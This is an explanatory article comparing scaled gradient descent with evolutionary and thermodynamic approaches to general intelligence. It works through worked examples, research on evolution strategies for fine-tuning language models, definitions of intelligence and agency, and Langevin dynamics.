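# Does general intelligence need evolutionary or thermodynamic processes, or is scaled gradient descent enough?

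## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are neural networks with billions of parameters, which their developers set mainly by gradient descent. Gradient descent measures the network's error, calculates which small change to the parameters would reduce it fastest, makes that change, and repeats.

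Researchers disagree about whether gradient descent, run at ever larger scale, can produce general intelligence. Some think it can, or already has. Others think something is missing, but disagree about what: evolution without a fixed goal, a physical process sustained by a constant flow of energy, or a living body that has to maintain itself. Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by "needs", "evolution" and "general intelligence".

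### Gradient descent with one parameter

Suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w to get its output. The right answer for an input of 2 is 6, so w should be 3. Training starts from a guess, say w = 1, which gives an output of 2. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (2 − 6)² = 16.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For this loss it equals 2 × (output − answer) × input, which is 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means the loss falls as w rises, so gradient descent raises w by the size of the gradient times a small step size that the engineer chooses. With a step size of 0.05, w goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss drops to 5.76. The next gradient is −9.6, which takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps shrink as the gradient gets closer to zero, and w approaches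 3.

Going through all of a huge training set before every step would be wasteful, so engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). As *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, SGD draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and takes a step. The toy task shows the effect of this randomness if we add another example, with input 1 and answer 3.5. The best compromise is now w = 3.1. At w = 3.2, the example with input 2 pushes w down and the one with input 1 pushes it up, so a step that uses only one of them may move w away from 3.1. Over many steps these errors roughly cancel. SGD therefore already involves some chance, but in the choice of data rather than in random changes to the parameters.

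Backpropagation makes it practical to compute the gradient for a network with billions of parameters. Changing each parameter slightly in turn and rerunning the network to measure the effect on the loss would take billions of runs per step. Backpropagation finds the slope for every parameter with one forward and one backward pass. A network is a chain of simple operations, and by the chain rule of calculus, the slope for an early parameter is the product of the slopes of the operations between it and the loss. The algorithm starts at the loss and works backwards layer by layer, reusing the products it has already computed. *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart et al., 1986) gave the classic statement of the method and reported that units in the middle of a network came to represent important features of the task.

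### Variation and selection

Evolution can work on the same toy task. Three copies of the network with w = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have losses of 25, 16 and 9. If the worst copy leaves no offspring, the middle one leaves one, and the best leaves two, the average w rises from 1 to 1.33 in the next generation without anyone calculating a gradient. Mutation, a small random change to each offspring, then supplies new values. Without it, no copy's w could exceed 1.5.

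Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, holds that the Darwinian framework applies beyond biology, wherever there is inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, including in neural networks. The arithmetic of selection is also close to that of gradient descent. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that selection changes the average of a trait by the slope of fitness against the trait, times the variance of the trait in the population. In the example, the slope is 2 and the variance is 1/6, which gives the rise of 1/3. Gradient descent also multiplies a slope, in its case by the step size. In selection, the slope comes from comparing the members of a population, whereas in gradient descent it is calculated at a single point.

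Grimmer goes further and proves that SGD, with a particular kind of noise added, is a faithful simulation of an evolving asexual population. On this view, equating evolution with gradient-free search has no basis in the mathematics of evolution. It comes from one tradition in computing, which includes evolution strategies (methods that try random changes to the parameters and move towards those that score best). Frank calls the shared equation a notational partition of change, so it cannot be used to tell which procedure gets further on a hard problem. The mathematical link does make it look weak to object that gradient descent does not climb by selection, so critics who say that today's AI lacks evolution need to mean something more. Usually they mean that it lacks evolution's setting, which has many lineages, no fixed target, and an environment that keeps changing.

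### Equilibrium, entropy and energy

The physical arguments use the terms thermal equilibrium, entropy and dissipation. A hot cup of coffee cools until it reaches the temperature of the room. It is then in thermal equilibrium with the room, meaning that no net heat flows between them and nothing changes on the large scale. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements of the particles fit what an observer sees from outside. Heat spread through a room has far more such arrangements than heat in a cup, which is why the coffee never reheats itself. Dissipation is the irreversible conversion of usable energy into less usable forms, typically heat, as when a car brakes.

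Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. At a fixed temperature T it is F = E − TS, where E is the energy and S the entropy, and a system left alone at that temperature settles where F is lowest. When T is low the energy term dominates, as *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains, and the system takes up a low-energy arrangement. When T is high, entropy counts for more. (Neuroscientists use "free energy" for a statistical quantity as well, which is a different thing.)

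*The Physical Origins of Entropy Production, Free Energy Dissipation* (2009) distinguishes processes that run down by themselves from driven ones, which need a continuous supply of energy, and gives the living cell as an example of the driven kind. A system is far from equilibrium when such a supply keeps it well away from balance. A dissipative structure is an ordered pattern that lasts only while the energy flows, such as the rolling cells in a pan of heated oil, a hurricane, or an organism. According to *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025), living things are never in equilibrium because they constantly exchange matter and energy with their surroundings.

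Distance from thermodynamic equilibrium is not sufficient for intelligence, though it may still be necessary. Djordjevic (2026) points out in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that hurricanes and flames build or maintain order, and nobody considers them intelligent.

### Needed in principle, needed in practice, or only useful

A process is needed in principle if no system without it could be generally intelligent, whatever its resources. *Naturalizing relevance realization* makes a claim this strong when it argues that organisms set their own goals and that no algorithm can completely capture how they pick out what is relevant to them. If that is right, and general intelligence requires this ability, a larger computer will not help.

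A process is needed in practice if general intelligence is possible without it but would take more resources than anyone could supply. For example, one could in principle find a good network by trying every setting of its parameters, but a network with just 300 parameters that each take two values has more settings than the observable universe has atoms. Someone who thinks gradient descent would produce general intelligence only with an absurd amount of data and electricity is claiming that another process is needed in practice.

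The weakest claim is that an evolutionary or thermodynamic process is an advantage. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) recommends hardware that computes with physical fluctuations because it could save energy. That recommendation would still hold if ordinary chips could do the same tasks. Evidence that a process helps is easy to mistake for evidence that nothing works without it.

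### Where the process might be missing

Each of these claims can be about the rule that updates the parameters, the wider search around that rule, or the physical material the system runs on.

| Level | What it covers | Usual choice for large models | What critics propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update rule | How the parameters change at each step | SGD with backpropagation | Random variation and selection |
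| Wider search | The objective, the number of candidates, what survives | An objective that developers fix, and designs that they pick | A population in open-ended search |
| Physical substrate | What carries out the computation | Digital chips | Thermodynamic hardware, or a living body |

People often mix up the first two rows. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) observed that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture, starting state and way of learning, whereas gradient descent is itself a way of learning that engineers choose. Gradient descent would then correspond to learning within one lifetime. Steven Byrnes replied that this was basically correct, but noted that others think learning within a lifetime matters less. Engineers also try out architectures and objectives, keep what works and vary it again, which is a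 kind of selection. Anyone who says that modern AI lacks an evolutionary process therefore has to say whether this counts as one.

The levels also vary independently. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* uses gradient descent to train a thermodynamic computer that operates out of equilibrium. The paper also suggests that a genetic algorithm, which works by mutation and selection, could later retrain the physical device to allow for flaws in its parts. Conversely, biologists have long run evolution on ordinary digital computers, in artificial-life platforms such as Tierra and Avida. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) places intelligent systems far from equilibrium but treats intelligence as "substrate-neutral", meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular material.

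### What counts as general intelligence

The broadest reading goes by performance. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over all computable environments of this kind. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, does very well in one of them and badly in nearly all the others, so it scores below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

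The formula doesn't limit how an agent works internally. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment at once and whose definition includes no population, energy flow or body. AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it, and it proves nothing about what is needed in practice. But it does show that, on this reading, anyone who claims a process is necessary in principle must claim that some behaviour is impossible for any system without that process.

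*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Chollet rejects performance as the measure because developers can produce skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone shows little. When the definition is applied to neural networks, the "intelligent system" is the procedure that generates and trains the network, and the finished network is only a "skill program". Gradient descent is therefore part of what is being measured.

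*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) turns this into a test by counting the actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment and comparing that number with the number humans take. Systems that perform equally well can differ greatly in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on Chollet's puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, and that Chollet's definition may be so narrow that it measures only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet accepts that other definitions may also be valid.

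*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) sets three conditions for autonomous agency. The system must produce or sustain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. Its norms, meaning what is good or bad for it, must come from that self-maintenance. And it must be the source of its own interaction with the world. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and its membrane, sugar is good for it because it fuels that metabolism, and the cell steers itself. *OpenLife* (2026) states the core idea more briefly, as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence.

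*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses a looser definition of agency. It grades agency by how stable a system's preferences are, how far it works without supervision and how well it sticks to a goal, and it treats agency as separate from intelligence. A current language model running as a software agent can have some degree of agency by these measures. The dispute over whether evolutionary or thermodynamic processes are necessary concerns the more demanding definition.

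### One system, two verdicts

Whether large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, count as generally intelligent depends on how the term is defined. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, 2026) that they do "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their evidence is the models' performance: conversation, olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They do not think intelligence requires a body, and give the example of Stephen Hawking, who dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthetic speech (reported by Johnson, University of California). They also say that greater autonomy does not make a system more intelligent.

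Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models do things that require high intelligence in humans, but conclude that the models are not autonomous agents, because they do not sustain themselves and their training follows a loss function that is "completely extrinsic" to them. They concede that tools, memory and planning go some way towards meeting a third condition, that a model be the source of its actions, but these additions do not meet the other two. The models' rapid gains in capability since then do not meet those two conditions either.

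Both verdicts can be true. A language model does well when judged by performance but fails as an autonomous agent, while the bacterium is an agent with almost no general competence. For Legg and Hutter, the environment supplies the goal through the reward signal, whereas for Barandiaran and Almendros, a system whose goal comes from outside is not an autonomous agent. Concluding from this that language models lack general intelligence requires the further premise that general intelligence depends on this kind of agency, which Chen and colleagues deny.

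### What would refute a claim of necessity

A single system that lacks the process and is generally intelligent on the agreed reading would refute "needed in principle", however expensive it was. To refute "needed in practice", such a system must also be affordable, or there must be good grounds to forecast an affordable one. Those forecasts can draw on scaling laws, the formulas that predict a network's loss from its size, data and computing power. An affordable system would refute both claims, but not the claim that the process is an advantage. Only a comparison of systems with and without the process, on the same tasks and the same budget, could refute that claim, by showing that the process brings no benefit.

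If scaled gradient descent stalled before reaching general intelligence, that would not show that evolutionary or thermodynamic processes are needed, because something else might be missing. A critic would also have to show that adding the favoured process restarts progress.

No experiment could refute some versions of the claim. If only self-maintaining things count as intelligent, a language model's test scores are irrelevant, and the dispute is over whether to adopt that definition. A similar problem arises if evolution anywhere in a system's past satisfies the requirement. Language models would qualify because they learn from text that living, evolved people wrote. Barandiaran and Almendros remark that ChatGPT has no way of organising words around mothers or mice except through those human traces. Every other machine that humans build would qualify too, so the claim would give no guidance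 on how to train one. The claim is worth testing only if it concerns a process within the system's own training or operation.

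## Evolution strategies and how far they differ from gradient descent

Evolution strategies (ES) have scaled further than other evolutionary methods for training neural networks. Since 2025, researchers have used ES to tune language models of up to 14 billion parameters without backpropagation. ES still resembles gradient descent, because it estimates a gradient by trial and error.

### One round of the algorithm

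In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues start from one set of parameters, the parent, and repeat five steps:

1. Make N copies of the parent and add random noise to every parameter of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve, and a number σ sets its typical size.
2. Run every copy on the task and record its reward.
3. Subtract the average reward from each copy's reward and divide by the spread, so that good copies get a positive score and poor ones a negative score.
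4. Multiply each copy's noise by its score, average over the copies, and move the parent by that average times a step size α.
5. Discard the copies.

A copy with a negative score still contributes, because its noise is subtracted. No copy survives into the next round, so there are no lineages. The original evolution strategy of 1965 was closer to selection as people usually understand it, because it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, 2026).

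### Where the gradient comes in

Take a network with one parameter, and let f(x) be its reward when the parameter is x. If the parent sits at μ, each copy sits at x = μ + σv, where v is a random number from a standard bell curve. The average reward of the copies is

J(μ) = E[f(μ + σv)]

where E stands for the average over the noise. J is a smoothed version of f, because at each point it averages f over a neighbourhood whose width depends on σ.

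Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, derive the slope of J from the noise distribution alone. Write the average as an integral of f(x) times the height of the bell curve at x. When μ moves, f stays where it is and only the bell curve shifts. The height of the curve at x changes at a rate of (x − μ)/σ² times the height itself. The slope of J is therefore

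J′(μ) = E[f(x) × (x − μ)/σ²] = (1/σ) × E[v × f(μ + σv)]

The right-hand side contains no derivative of f, so we can estimate it by running the network with N random values of v, multiplying each v by the resulting reward, and averaging. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, which approximates the exact average with an average over random samples. It is the same as step 4 of the algorithm, apart from constants that can be included in the step size. Subtracting the average reward in step 3 removes a lot of noise and hardly changes the expected result, because positive and negative values of v cancel.

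A common refinement tries every v with both signs. One such pair gives the estimate

v × [f(μ + σv) − f(μ − σv)] / (2σ)

Suppose f(x) = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3, and the parent is at x = 1. With σ = 0.1 and v = ±1, the two copies are at 1.1 and 0.9, and their rewards are −3.61 and −4.41. The rewards differ by 0.80 over a distance of 0.2, so the gradient estimate is 4. The derivative of f is −2(x − 3), which is also 4 at x = 1. The match is exact because the curvature of f lowers both rewards by the same amount, 0.01, which cancels in the subtraction.

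The slope of J can differ from the slope of f. Suppose the reward is 0 below x = 3 and 1 from there on, as when an answer is either wrong or right. At x = 1 the derivative of f is zero, so gradient descent on f does not move the parent. With σ = 1, about 2.3% of the copies land beyond 3, and J has a slope of 0.054 at x = 1, so ES moves the parent towards 3. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) used ES with a reward of this sort to make a model's statement about whether it knows an answer match whether it then answers correctly. The reward compares two separate runs of the model, and backpropagation cannot pass through that comparison. With ES, a score for how well such statements separate right from wrong answers rose from 0.29 to 1.02 in a model with 3 billion parameters.

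Smoothing also favors broad hills over tall peaks much narrower than σ, which barely show up in J. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Lehman and colleagues trained a network of nearly 167,000 parameters both with ES and with an ordinary finite-difference gradient. The ES networks were more robust to changes in their parameters. ES with a large σ therefore optimizes a somewhat different objective from gradient descent on f, but it does so by climbing a gradient.

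### The price of many parameters

A single pair of copies is enough to estimate the slope when there is one parameter, but with d parameters it measures the slope along only one random direction out of d, and the other directions contribute only noise. For a reward that is linear over the range of the perturbations, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the expected squared error of the estimate, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is (d + 1)/N, where N is the number of directions sampled.

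For 7 billion parameters and 30 directions, that ratio is about 230 million, so the error is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. To shrink the error to the length of the gradient, ES would need about 7 billion directions at every step, whereas backpropagation needs only two passes. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes the same problem in terms of angles. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost every random direction is close to 90° from the useful one, and the useless movement accumulates from step to step.

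Earlier ES experiments used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues used a population of 30 on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Thirty copies for billions of parameters

Qiu and colleagues compared ES with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to hit a target. For example, 950 can be made from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. GRPO has the model write several answers to each question, scores them, and uses backpropagation to make the better ones more likely. Both methods have to learn from random trials because the reward for Countdown has no derivative, but GRPO varies the model's words while ES varies its parameters.

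The 3-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-3B solved 10.0% of the puzzles before tuning, 32.5% after GRPO and 60.5% after ES. Across seven models, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points and GRPO by about 21. All the ES runs used the same settings, while GRPO's settings were optimized separately for each model. In most cases, ES matched the final accuracy of reinforcement learning with fewer than a fifth as many training evaluations.

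Qiu and colleagues could only guess why 30 copies were enough. They cited *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), in which Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta found that tuning a pretrained language model works about as well when training can change only a small number of combinations of its parameters. In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Liang, Song and colleagues similarly propose that a small set of sharply curved directions accounts for most of the improvement, in which case most of the billions of dimensions would hardly matter to the task.

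In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the altered model did better on a task than the original. The proportion that improved rose steadily with model size. They then tried a method with no training steps, which draws thousands of random perturbations, keeps the 50 best models, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. On the same training budget, it mostly matched or beat GRPO and ES, although each answer then takes 50 times as much compute, and some of the gain came from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

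Gan and Isola report that good solutions are so rare around an untrained network that finding them takes a structured search such as gradient descent. Pretraining by gradient descent had already moved the large models to weights around which almost any method can find good solutions, so the success of ES with 30 copies is weak evidence that evolution can replace gradient descent.

But the abundance of good neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Dailey and colleagues found that ES keeps improving the parent even when all its copies are worse than it. They saw this when tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles using 30 copies, and when training a 60,000-parameter image classifier from random values. Early in training, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Later almost none did, but the parent's accuracy kept rising.

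Their explanation is that noise vectors with billions of entries all have nearly the same length, so the curvature of the reward landscape lowers every copy's reward by about the same amount. Step 3 removes this shared loss by subtracting the average, and the remaining differences show which copies moved slightly in a good direction. Smaller perturbations did produce copies that scored higher than the parent, but training then made less progress because small irregularities in the reward obscured the differences between copies.

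Their model also gives a reason for the number 30. The expected gain from one step is roughly

α × σ × |g|² / s − α² × C / (2N)

where |g| is the length of the gradient, s is the spread of the copies' rewards, and C is the total downward curvature over all directions. The first term is the progress along the gradient, and it does not depend on N. The second is the cost of wandering sideways, which falls as N grows. Once that cost is small, extra copies add nothing, and in the Sudoku runs the gains levelled off at about 30. A landscape that is flat in most directions has a small C, so this account fits well with the one from Liang and colleagues.

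In Dailey and colleagues' formula, all the expected gain comes from the part of the step that lies along the gradient. This suggests that the mechanism is less distinct from gradient descent than they claim when they call it a paradigm shift. They also tested a purer form of selection, moving the parent only towards the best of the 30 copies. That worked, but clearly less well than averaging over all of them.

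The normalisation in step 3 may also be part of the reason the usual recipe needs 30 copies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces the failure of very small populations to this step. With two copies, normalised scores show which copy did better but not by how much. Turning normalisation off prevented collapse in runs with two copies and right-or-wrong rewards. MeZO, an optimizer that Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2023 to save memory, tries just one direction per step, with both signs. It works with so few because its reward is graded, based on the probability that the model gives to the correct text.

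### How ES compares with reinforcement learning

ES's large advantage over GRPO has not held up well in later comparisons. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the ES code from Qiu and colleagues with a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO did better in seven of eight combinations of model and task. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compared the two methods on a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and ES did slightly better on all four tasks when it ran for 300 rounds.

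| Countdown accuracy (%) | Model | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6 | 15.2 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 74.5 | 78.6 |

On the same Qwen model, GRPO scored almost four times as high in the second study as in the first. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the gap. ES beat one version of GRPO by 22 points and lost to another by 3, which shows that it can compete, as few people expected, but not that it is generally better.

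The two methods produce models with very different parameters. Hoy and colleagues trained one model on four tasks in turn with each method. ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in a direction almost at right angles to GRPO's. Even so, when they blended the two final models in various proportions, the blends performed about as well as the originals.

Their theory splits the movement of ES into a part that resembles gradient descent and accounts for the learning, and a random walk through directions that don't affect the task. If the walk dominates, the distance moved after T rounds should be about α√(Td/N). With their settings (α = 0.00075, T = 100 rounds, d = 4 billion parameters and N = 30 copies), the formula gives roughly 87, and they measured 87.28 after the first task. So nearly all the distance that ES covers is irrelevant to the task, and the small remainder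 accounts for the improvement.

The walk doesn't harm performance on the task being trained, but it sometimes harms other abilities. In the same experiment, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. But on a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi and colleagues saw a sharper loss in a smaller model. Its Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 rounds of ES, but its score on HellaSwag, a test of earlier abilities, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable under GRPO.

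Qiu and colleagues had reported the opposite on a task that rewarded short answers, where ES changed the model's general behaviour less than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues got a similar result for the first task in their sequence, but the wider drift appeared as they added more tasks.

If random variation is valuable in itself, the walk may be a useful ingredient that gradient descent lacks. The evidence for this is slight. Under ES, accuracy in chemistry rose from about 63% to 69% before any training on chemistry, while GRPO showed hardly any such effect. But nobody has shown that the random walk caused the rise, and accuracy on reading comprehension, another untrained task, fell slightly. Tests also found a loss of general knowledge. *Hyper-ES* treats the walk as a defect and restricts the search to a small space built from descent directions, which brings ES closer to gradient descent.

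### A million copies of a small model

All of these experiments started from models that gradient descent had already trained. Sarkar and colleagues also used ES to train a language model from scratch, with a population of 1,048,576 copies. Ordinary ES could not have handled that many copies efficiently, because each copy needs its own random noise for every parameter. Most of a network's parameters sit in large tables called weight matrices, and a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix requires almost 17 million random numbers per copy.

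Their method, EGGROLL, draws only two lists of 4,096 numbers, a and b, and gives the entry in row i and column j the noise a(i) × b(j). A matrix built this way has rank one, the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have. The chip can then do the large multiplication by the original matrix in the standard efficient way for all copies, and add a quick correction for each. On billion-parameter models with large populations, training ran about a hundred times faster than with ordinary ES. The total update isn't limited to rank one, because it sums many different noise matrices.

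The model trained from scratch was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. All its weights were 8-bit integers, which made it a poor fit for backpropagation, which relies on smooth changes. Its best test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits it needed to encode each byte of text (blind guessing would need 8). A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, reached 3.58 when trained with backpropagation.

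The two models had the same number of layers, the same width and the same amount of text per step. They differed in architecture, number format and computation, with the largest-population ES run taking around 180 times as many GPU-hours. The comparison can't show that ES is a better training rule, because the recurrent design or the extra computation could account for its lead. It does show that ES can train a small language model without a gradient-trained starting point. The result was much worse with a population of only two, which Sarkar and colleagues liken to MeZO. Small populations that work for fine-tuning don't work for training from scratch, and a large model would make the shortage of sampled directions worse.

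EGGROLL needs less memory for fine-tuning than methods based on backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues used it to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model for which GRPO would not fit in memory. This raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%.

### Does EGGROLL follow a gradient?

Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average ES update approaches the ordinary gradient of f as the number of parameters d grows, as long as σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A noise vector has length of about σ√d, so under this condition the perturbations shrink toward zero, and any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance. They call this linearisation and extend it to EGGROLL under somewhat stricter conditions. If σ shrinks more slowly than 1/√d, the update can grow without limit even on some simple cubic functions.

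This result describes a limit, and real runs may be far from it. With σ = 0.001 and 7 billion parameters, the noise vector has a length of about 84, and Dailey and colleagues measured large curvature at that distance. But curvature by itself cancels out, as it did in the example with −(x − 3)², so only more complicated bends in the landscape bias the average direction.

Kaya and Hashemi prove that an update of this type is guaranteed to be the gradient of some function only if the noise is equally likely to point in every direction. Ordinary ES noise meets this condition, but EGGROLL's doesn't, because its perturbations all have a special structure. EGGROLL's average update therefore need not be the gradient of any function. Following a gradient uphill never leads back to the starting point, but following an update without this guarantee can. Kaya and Hashemi also construct a function on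 which rank-one EGGROLL moves away from a maximum that gradient ascent would settle on.

Taken literally, this makes EGGROLL a non-gradient method, but the exception has little effect in practice. EGGROLL recovers the gradient exactly on any quadratic function, and the counterexample depends on perturbations large enough to leave the region where a quadratic is a good approximation. Kaya and Hashemi also compared the average update with the gradient from backpropagation in small blocks of a real language model, and found a cosine of 0.98 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction. Rank-one noise also barely increases the random error, by about 0.1% over ordinary ES for a matrix 4,096 numbers wide.

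EGGROLL evaluates each direction twice, once with each sign. They then developed LOO-ROLL, a version that evaluates each direction once and compares the result with the average of all the other copies. For the same number of evaluations, this roughly halves the squared error. They tested both methods for equal amounts of time in fourteen settings, on models with up to 14 billion parameters. LOO-ROLL was significantly better in eleven settings and significantly worse in none. On a 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 71.2% to 79.1%. When the methods had equal numbers of evaluations instead, the differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The gain came from fitting more updates into the same time, which is also why engineers look for ways to compute gradients faster in ordinary training.

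### Methods that estimate no gradient

Neuroevolution, which trains neural networks by mutation and selection, can follow a gradient without averaging over a population. It can change a network at random and keep the change if it helps. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2021), Whitelam and colleagues proved that this process is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise when the mutations are small. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise and leaves plain gradient descent. Their simulations showed the same correspondence for mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

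The 1965 contest between parent and offspring, which accepts only improvements, also follows the gradient on average if its mutations are small enough. Over a short distance, the loss is nearly a tilted plane, so half of all directions lead downhill. The accepted mutations are spread evenly around the steepest downhill direction, so their sideways components cancel on average. Grimmer's proof about SGD and asexual populations supports the same conclusion.

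The correspondence with gradient descent breaks down in genetic algorithms that use crossover, as many do. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, and crossover builds a child from some of one parent's parameters and some of another's. If the parents are far apart, the child can land far from both, where the slopes around the parents don't predict its reward. Large mutations have the same effect, and a single one can cross a region of low reward that would stop any method that climbs in small steps.

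Unlike changes to its weights, changes to a network's architecture are discrete. Adding a unit or a connection changes the number of parameters, and one can't add a small fraction of a unit to measure its effect. NEAT, for example, evolves a network's wiring together with its weights. Gradients can still guide discrete choices. The derivation of ES needs a smooth distribution over candidates but not a smooth reward, so a search can follow a gradient with respect to the probabilities of different designs. A search is free of gradients only if it makes discrete changes and selects among them directly.

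By this standard, ES and MeZO are effectively gradient methods, and so is mutation with selection when the mutations are small. They estimate the slope from rewards instead of using backpropagation. EGGROLL and LOO-ROLL belong with them for practical purposes, despite the exceptions that Kaya and Hashemi found. Genetic algorithms that rely on crossover or large jumps work differently from gradient descent, as do searches that change the architecture. Gan and Isola's method of random guessing and voting also doesn't follow a slope, but it depends on a model that gradient descent has already trained.

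Evolutionary methods that really differ from gradient descent have a much weaker record on large networks. Qiu and colleagues cite genetic algorithms that used only mutation and worked on networks of up to about 4 million parameters. They also cite a 2024 study in which Sanchez Carmona and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to tune about 9.5 million parameters of a language model, and it did worse than Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. Evolution has been used more with trained networks than to train them, for instance to choose how to merge several models or to search for programs with a language model's help.

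## Learning methods and chips that borrow from thermodynamics

A speck of dust in a glass of water sinks under its own weight while water molecules knock it about at random. Several machine-learning methods similarly combine downhill movement with random exploration, and some companies now build chips that use their own electrical noise for part of the computation. Nearly all of these methods still use a gradient, either to drive the physical process or to set its parameters, although they can look like alternatives to gradient descent.

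### Gradient descent with heat added

Physicists describe the speck with the Langevin equation. For one coordinate x and an energy E(x), a computer can follow it in small steps:

x ← x − ε × E′(x) + √(2εT) × ξ

Here E′ is the slope of the energy, ε is the step size, T is the temperature, and ξ is a random number drawn at each step from a standard normal distribution. Without the last term, this is gradient descent with the energy as the loss. The noise in that term keeps x from ever settling at one value. If the steps are small, the share of time that x spends near each value becomes proportional to exp(−E(x)/T), which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

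The energy function E(x) = (x² − 1)² has two valleys, with floors of energy 0 at x = −1 and x = 1, separated by a hill of height 1 at x = 0. Gradient descent from x = 0.5 moves into the right-hand valley and stays there. Thermal noise can carry x over the hill, at a rate that contains the factor exp(−ΔE/T), where ΔE is the height of the hill above the floor. This factor is about 0.00005 at T = 0.1 and 0.14 at T = 0.5, so raising the temperature fivefold makes escape about 3,000 times as frequent. With a step size of ε = 0.01, a formula by the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives a crossing time of roughly 2.4 million steps at the lower temperature and roughly 800 at the higher one.

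Noise therefore lets a search escape a valley, which plain gradient descent cannot do. But a hot system leaves good valleys as readily as bad ones of equal depth, so simulated annealing, an optimization method from the 1980s, starts hot and cools slowly.

### How thermal is the noise in SGD?

The random batches of SGD already put noise into ordinary training. In the toy task with two examples (answers 6 and 3.5), the best compromise is w = 3.1, where one example gives a gradient of 0.8 and the other −0.8. With a step size of 0.05, a step that uses only one example moves w by 0.04, so w jitters around 3.1 like a warm particle in a valley. Matching this jitter to the last term of the Langevin equation gives a temperature of 0.016. The temperature generally rises with the step size and falls as batches get larger.

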